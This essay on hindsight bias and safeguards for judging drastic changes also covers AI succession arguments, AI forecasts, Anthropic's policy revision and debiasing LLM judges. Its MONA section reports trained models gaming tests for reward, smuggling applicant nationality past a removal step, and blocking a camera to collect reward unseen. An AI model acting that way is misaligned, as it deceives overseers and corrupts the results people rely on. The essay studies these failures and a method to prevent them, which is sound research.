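A few writers defend in advance an outcome that most people would consider the worst possible. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, helped found reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes RLHF. In a February talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) suggested seeing AI as the universe's "inevitable next big step". He said that people who see it that way should welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

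Sutton gave his reasons for the word "inevitable" in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that no government or organization speaks for humanity, so nobody can impose a single plan. He also said that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that AI, or humans enhanced by AI, will succeed people as they are now.

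Sutton also makes moral and political arguments. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, describes his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes him as saying in Singapore that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control". He fears that a central authority would abuse its power, and he regards cooperation as the source of everything good in the world.

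Sutton's four steps may establish that succession is likely, but they can't show that it is good. People don't usually treat the inevitability of death as a reason to hasten it. Laurin found that people warm to a change once it takes effect, which is a reason to be wary when someone moves straight from "it will happen" to "we should welcome it". Sutton may, however, have reached the two conclusions separately.

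The argument about slavery is stronger if AI systems can have interests of their own. But it supports sharing the world with them, or not building them, at least as well as it supports handing the world over to them. The argument about central control has force whether or not one supports succession, because governments do abuse emergency powers. It also counts against any successor that holds all the power.

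Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market research company, sets more conditions. He defines a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life in our place. It would have to be conscious and keep developing new abilities and forms of value. In his view, what matters is that life continues to flourish and expand, and humanity is only its present carrier. He supports international governance of AI, partly because a race among companies could produce a successor that is powerful but worthless.

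One objection is that nobody has a reliable test for consciousness. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a future society with extremely complex technology in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from it. A mistake about this would be permanent, and no people would be left to notice it. Another objection is that even a worthy successor would not compensate the people it replaced. Faggella counts value in the universe as a whole, but a parent who wants her children to grow old is not asking for equal value somewhere else.

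Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, explains the appeal of such views psychologically. People who build AI, or who feel unable to stop it, find the danger painful to think about. Believing that replacement is noble or unavoidable relieves that discomfort, so Kulveit expects such beliefs to spread whether or not they are true. His explanation resembles Brehm's account of why women preferred the toaster they had chosen. It doesn't refute Sutton or Faggella, because a comforting belief can be correct, and critics of AI may have comforting beliefs too.

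Both men are making value judgments before the event, as Marinetti did when he praised war in 1909, so they are not rationalizing in hindsight. Judging in advance has advantages. The AI they hope will replace humanity has not yet altered their values, people who disagree can still argue with them, and Faggella's conditions describe outcomes he would have to call failures. A standard written now could also be used to expose a later rationalization, if people come to praise a successor that fails it.

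People can also excuse a catastrophe by repeating judgments made before it happened. If an AI system caused mass deaths and the survivors called this a painful step in the development of the universe, they would be rationalizing in hindsight, even if they took every word from a talk given in 2026.

### When the critics were right and nobody minds

A 2025 essay on LessWrong argued that past doomers, who warned that some innovation would ruin society, were often right about its effects. We consider them wrong, it said, because we no longer share the values that made those effects seem terrible. Socrates, as Plato portrays him, warned that writing would weaken memory, and literate people do memorize far less than reciters of epic poetry did. The essay also pointed out that we seldom sing together for entertainment, and that children no longer roam alone as they used to.

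In the discussion that followed, one commenter gave religion as an example. Many early Americans would be appalled by how secular their country has become, and might think the loss outweighed all its industrial wealth. Most people today think past changes in values were improvements, yet they would be horrified if their descendants abandoned everything they believe in. These two reactions are hard to defend together unless values happened to peak in our lifetimes.

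Other commenters thought the essay had chosen its examples selectively. Opponents of gay marriage predicted that it would lead to legal bestiality, and parents feared that Dungeons & Dragons would lead to satanism, but neither happened. To find out how often such warnings come true, someone would have to collect them without knowing the results, and nobody in the discussion had done so. Some changes that critics blamed on a new law or invention had also begun before it. Attitudes to sex, for instance, had loosened before gay marriage became legal.

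The commenters disagreed most usefully about the year 2000 problem. Many computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and some people predicted disaster when 1999 ended. The better warnings were specific enough to guide repairs. An engineer could set a system's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999 and see what failed. Little went wrong in the end, and many people now remember the scare as a hoax. One commenter had heard that countries that did little to prepare also had few problems. Others replied that those countries had fewer computers or used foreign software that somebody else had repaired.

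A warning that people act on can look foolish afterwards. If developers fix a dangerous fault in an AI system because critics pointed it out, a later generation may remember only that the critics predicted a disaster that never came. It would then judge the critics too harshly, even if nobody's values had changed.

The best reply to the essay is that people raised with a technology may judge it better because they have learned what it is like to live with it, which its first critics could only imagine. One commenter claimed that values change mainly because older people die and younger ones replace them, which would leave little room for learning. But American approval of the Hiroshima bombing fell a long way while many adults of 1945 were still alive, which is some evidence against the commenter's claim.

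People also don't accept everything they grow up with. Many people born after 1945 hate nuclear weapons, though they have lived with them all their lives, and some people who grew up with social media wish it had never existed. Because familiarity doesn't always produce approval, people's approval of something they grew up with is some evidence that it is good.

A later judgment of a change is more informative when the judges can still see what they lost. A reader can learn what writing did to memory, and could explain to a reciter that a library holds more poems than anyone can memorize. The reciter might still object, but would understand the reason. It is harder to learn what singing with the neighbours most evenings was like, because a person who has never done it has only descriptions. Children who learn to write essays with AI, or who confide in a chatbot before they confide in a friend,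 may one day know the alternatives only from descriptions.

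## Evidence on safeguards

People who live before a change can write down what they expect and what would count as failure, while later generations may have only descriptions of what the change replaced. Medical researchers have recorded their expectations in advance on a large scale, so there is some evidence of whether doing so helps.

### Registering heart trials

A drug trial can measure dozens of things, including blood pressure, heart attacks, strokes and deaths. If the researchers decide which measure counts after seeing the results, they have a good chance of finding one that improved. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on any single measure. Across 20 independent measures, the chance that it appears beneficial on at least one is

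1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Registration prevents researchers from choosing their main measure of success, called the primary outcome, after seeing the results, because they have already entered it in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov.

In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered in advance, and only 2 (8%) found a benefit.

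Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their researchers had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have looked much as it did before 2000.

Several other things changed around that time. Kaplan and Irvin rule out tougher comparisons as an explanation, because about the same share of trials used a placebo before 2000 (60%) as after (64%). They doubt that the drugs got worse, since nearly all the trials tested treatments that earlier research had covered. But they accept that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes any extra benefit harder to detect, and that the institute had become more involved in running the trials.

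The earlier trials also relied more on intermediate signs, such as weight or the narrowing of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. This doesn't explain the drop, because without the trials that relied on such signs, the tables in the paper still show a benefit in 7 of 14 trials before 2000 and 1 of 21 after.

None of the trials before 2000 were registered and all the later ones were, so no analysis of these 55 trials can fully separate the effect of registration from everything else that changed. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. The 8% rate among the later trials may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 very large trials in many areas of medicine, of which 33 (28%) favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

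A strict standard can also hide a real discovery. One of the early trials, the Coronary Drug Project, found no reduction in deaths by its planned end, but a later, unplanned follow-up found a lower death rate among patients who had taken niacin. Under registration, researchers can still report such a result if they present it as a new idea to test. AIM-HIGH, a registered trial from 2011, tested niacin in patients already taking statins and found no benefit.

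### Scoring forecasts of AI

Written forecasts protect against hindsight bias. In 1972 Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When the students later tried to recall their estimates, most remembered giving higher chances than they really had to events they believed had happened, an error that could be corrected only by checking the original forms.

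Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, made a similar check on 18 months of AI forecasts.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
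| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Expert forecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most forecasters but still gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. People who now find AI's progress in mathematics unsurprising would have trouble explaining such a low forecast.

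The verdict depends on which forecasts someone picks, though. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions, and by August it counted only one of the five settled ones as a hit. Its misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Todd agrees that company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Many of those predictions will therefore count as wrong if deadlines are enforced, even though a scorer who cares about direction will call them nearly right.

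Forecasts of test scores and revenue also don't commit anyone to a view of what would be bad. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment by now. If a large effect comes later, their forecasts will show whether they foresaw it, but not how much unemployment they would have considered unacceptable.

### A promise its author could rewrite

AI companies have written some standards for failure in advance. Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy implied that the company would stop developing and releasing more capable models if it could not keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. It turned many of the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

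The company's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying more bluntly that such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a second reason. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could trigger a very burdensome response.

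Standards set in advance have a general weakness, which is that when a threshold carries a large penalty, whoever does the measuring has a motive to measure generously. Registered drug trials avoid some of this problem because a patient's death is hard to reinterpret.

Critics saw the change as a broken promise. In November 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused it of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, announced its support for the statement in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). The word "quietly" does not fairly describe the February revision, which the company published with its reasons. But Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for letting people believe the old commitment was binding when a footnote allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors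 had weaker ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that readers could easily get that impression.

It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic was learning or rationalizing. It changed the standard before reaching the situation it feared, which is more like amending a clinical trial's registration than switching the outcome after seeing the results. But it could already see that compliance would become burdensome. Williams and Freund were fairly hostile to the new policy at first and became more positive as they studied it, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Someone attached to the old commitment could accept that argument but might add that an actual pause could have pushed governments to act.

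The new policy has its own standards. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic also chose the test and graded the result. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions of the policy between April and July 2026.

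Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. This is narrower than a halt to development, which the company's chief executive still considers "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). So a company may show restraint that no rule requires. But outsiders can't check such a decision against events as they could a rule, because the company makes and ends it at its own discretion.

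Drug researchers can't change their standards as easily as Anthropic can, because a public body runs the registry and leading journals refuse to publish unregistered trials. Publishing its standard didn't stop Anthropic from changing it, but the old versions remain public, so anyone can see what changed and the company can't pretend the earlier standard never existed.

### Imagining other endings

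Judges can also try to correct their own hindsight bias, which is modest on average in two reviews. Guilbault and colleagues found an effect of 0.39 standard deviations. An earlier review by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham, from 1991, pooled more than 120 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the judgment, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. The bias can be much larger in a particular case.

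The best-known remedy for hindsight bias is to argue for outcomes that didn't happen. In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues gave neuropsychologists a patient's history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which was correct. Those who first had to write down a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than those who did not.

The remedy of imagining other outcomes can backfire if people have to come up with too many. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) reused Fischhoff's example of the war between the British and the Gurkhas and asked people to list either two or ten ways it could have ended differently. Listing ten made the British victory seem more inevitable. People struggled to think of so many, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that a different outcome was unlikely.

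For a catastrophe, this exercise is mainly relevant to the claim that no milder course was available. But naming an alternative, such as keeping the New Economic Policy, doesn't show that it would have worked.

### Hiding the outcome from people

Keeping the outcome from the judges altogether is more reliable, because knowing it can affect their assessment. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to review cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had two versions, which differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of reviewers who considered the care appropriate by 31 percentage points.

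Knowing which result to expect also affects assessors. In 2012 Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues gathered 21 trials in which some assessors knew which patients had received the treatment and others were blinded. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by an average of 36%.

Another safeguard is to hide an AI judge's verdict from the people auditing it until they have reached their own. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* and cite an experiment in which wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms.

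An inquiry into an AI accident could use this method. Reviewers of OpenAI's Medicare breach, for example, could read about the company's precautions without learning that the damage was small. They would need documents from before the breach, since a summary written later can reveal the outcome, as happened in the hospital records that Zhu and colleagues studied.

Blinding helps people judge a decision but not a result. Nobody can say whether an industrial policy did more good than harm without knowing what it produced and how many people died. Blinding also doesn't work for famous events, because every competent historian of Ireland knows how the famine ended.

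### Giving an AI model a blinded copy

An AI model, unlike a person, can put the same question to a copy of itself that lacks a piece of information. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether this works better than telling a model to disregard the information. They used two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, and 65 decisions such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither gender nor race.

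The measure was the difference, in logits, between each answer and the model's answer to the ninth version. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so a difference of 1.34 means the odds differed by a factor of about 3.8, and a difference of 3.85 means a factor of 47.

| What the model had to do | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer, with no special instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
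| Avoid discriminating | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if it had never known them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer a version with those details removed, after seeing the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instruction most like asking a historian to forget how a war ended moved them furthest. The instructions reduced the average advantage of some groups over others, but they also changed many individual answers for no good reason. A nearly certain model can shift by several logits without changing its answer.

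When the models received the answer of a properly blinded copy, they mostly adopted it. Their answers were then closer to the blinded ones than when they had no instruction, and no group had a significant advantage. But the models rarely asked for a copy unless prompted, and when they tried to remove an applicant's gender themselves, they often left in a "he" or "she".

Christian and Mazor also tested whether models take the user's side in disputes, such as an argument between roommates about washing up. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. Letting it consult a blinded copy of itself, which wasn't told which party was the user, reduced the favouritism but didn't eliminate it. GPT-4.1 accepted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor call the remaining bias intentional, which may read too much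 into a seven-point gap. Auditors can at least find such cases, because each overruled verdict is recorded.

None of this involved hindsight. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer models on 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. The models estimated how likely an outcome was, either without knowing what had happened or after learning that it had occurred, with an instruction to set that knowledge aside. The measure was

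b = average of (estimate after learning the outcome − estimate beforehand)

Fischhoff's readers would have a large positive b. In the main test, b was slightly negative for all four model settings, which means the models had overcorrected a little. It was below zero by at least 1.2 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.3 and 2.4 for two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash. The instruction lowered Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points.

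The two studies together suggest that telling a model to disregard information can work for simple predictions and fail badly elsewhere. Neither study had a model judge whether a decision was justified. If the event is well known, a blinded copy, like a historian, has already learned the outcome, because removing Japan's surrender from a question doesn't change what the model learned in training. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before an event, but it would also learn the prejudices in those texts.

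### Choosing who judges

If an event has changed the people judging it, an obvious safeguard is to ask people it didn't change. Research on illness shows that this is useful but inconclusive. In 2006 Dylan Smith and colleagues asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid living with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. People who had one would give up relatively little, while the general public and former patients whose colostomies had been reversed would give up far more.

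The public may not have known what living with a colostomy is like, but the former patients had done it for months. They may have forgotten how well they coped, or the current patients may have adapted in a way that made their judgment less reliable. The comparison showed that approval depends on the judge's present situation, but not which group was right.

Opinions recorded in advance show who changed their mind. When Stockholm proposed charging drivers to enter the city, only about a third of residents supported the idea. After a trial that began in January 2006, a narrow majority of the city's voters backed the charge that September, and by 2011 support had reached about two-thirds. Traffic had fallen by roughly a fifth, so many people had presumably learned that the charge worked. But most voters in the neighbouring municipalities that held their own referendums opposed it, though many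 residents there paid it too. Their leaders had been the keenest to hold a vote, so these municipalities weren't a fair sample of the suburbs.

Testimony from people harmed by a change can fill the largest gap in most surveys, but hindsight bias can make victims think that officials must have known what would happen. An AI model that summarizes the surviving evidence is unlikely to make up for missing testimony. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe tests of eight AI judge designs on medical notes. The judges were good at detecting added or altered facts, but little better than chance at detecting missing ones.

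Judgments may also depend on who pays the judges. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those with industry sponsors were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions than those without. The heart trials show that registration can limit this tendency. Industry gave money or free drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, yet only two of the 25 found a benefit.

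Independent experts may still disagree. In another study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations, but their agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings mattered was only slight to fair. A larger panel does not help if its members make the same mistakes. In tests of a system for children's medicine, AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians.

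### Approving an AI's steps before the result

Developers can also change what they train an AI on, so that it gains nothing from a sequence of actions that produces a flattering result. Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method for this in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for everything that follows:

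r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA the action gets credit only for

r_t + A_t

where A_t is an overseer's approval of that step. The overseer may consider where the step is likely to lead, but must give the approval without looking at where it did lead.

In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a piece of software and then wrote the software, earning a reward if the software passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that thorough tests lead to a later reward of 4 and trivially easy ones to a reward of 10. If later rewards count in full, ordinary training favours the easy tests. Under MONA, the later reward does not affect the choice of tests, so if an overseer gives thorough tests an approval of 1 and easy ones 0, training favours the thorough tests.

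The real models behaved much like this. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, and its measured reward rose while its software got worse. With MONA, it didn't learn to do this, and it wrote better software. In two other experiments, MONA prevented behavior that ordinary training produced. In one, about loan applications, a model learned to smuggle information about an applicant's nationality past a step meant to remove it. In the other, a simulated agent learned to block a camera so that it could collect extra reward unseen.

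However, MONA can't teach an AI a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognize. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators at first took for a mistake, and it won the game. Overseers who approved each move in advance might well have trained AlphaGo not to play it. With MONA, developers also lose what they could learn by waiting, which was the main advantage of RLHS.

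Like other training that optimizes only one step ahead, MONA can still reward influence that works immediately, such as flattering the overseer. Approval in advance is also only as reliable as the judgment of the person who gives it. British ministers approved the famine policy in Ireland step by step, and Trevelyan would have rated most of those steps highly.

### One town, seven safeguards

Suppose a town of 1,000 people goes through a drastic redevelopment planned by an AI system. It leads to 120 deaths, and another 80 residents move away. Incomes rise by 15%. Five years later, 70% of the 800 remaining residents approve of the change.

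That is 560 people, or 56% of the original population, compared with 300 people, or 30%, who had accepted the plan before the redevelopment. The survey alone puts approval somewhere between 56%, if all the missing people are counted as opponents, and 76%, if all of them would have approved.

The table shows what each safeguard might add, with findings invented for the purpose.

| Safeguard | Finding | What it leaves open |
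|---|---|---|
| Standard set in advance | The council had defined failure as more than 10 deaths | Whether 10 was the right limit |
| Reviewers who don't know the outcome | 3 of 12 consider the precautions adequate | Whether the result was good |
| Opinions recorded by name | Of the 200 people missing, 20 had accepted the plan | Why others changed their minds |
| Comparison town | Acceptance of such plans rose there from 30% to 45% without any redevelopment | Whether the two towns were alike |
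| Testimony from those who left | 8 of the 80 approve | What the dead would have said |
| Independent investigators | In a secret ballot, 60% of the 800 approve | Whether their approval is deserved |
| Approval of each step in advance | Reviewers would have refused to close the hospital | Whether they would also have refused harmless steps |

The named records show that 280 of the remaining 800 had accepted the plan from the start, which is 35%. Five points of the apparent rise from 30% to 70% therefore came from losing opponents. The comparison town suggests that another 15 points would have come anyway, perhaps because opinion was shifting everywhere. The rise that might be due to living through the change is

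(70 − 35) − (45 − 30) = 20 points

Those 20 points could reflect learning, adaptation or fear of the council. The secret ballot suggests that fear accounts for about half of them. It also lowers the number of approving residents to 480, or 488 of the original 1,000 when the 8 who left are included. The council can therefore no longer claim a majority of the original residents unless it assumes that some of the dead would have approved.

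The safeguards can also contradict one another. The redevelopment failed by the council's written standard, yet most of the people who live with it approve of it, even in secret. A rule requiring a change to look better than inaction by both old and new values would have blocked it, since 70% of residents didn't accept it beforehand.

More data would narrow some of these gaps, and a better plan might have kept the hospital open. But someone would still have to decide whether a 15% rise in income for 800 people could make up for 120 deaths, which nobody can work out from the percentages in the table.
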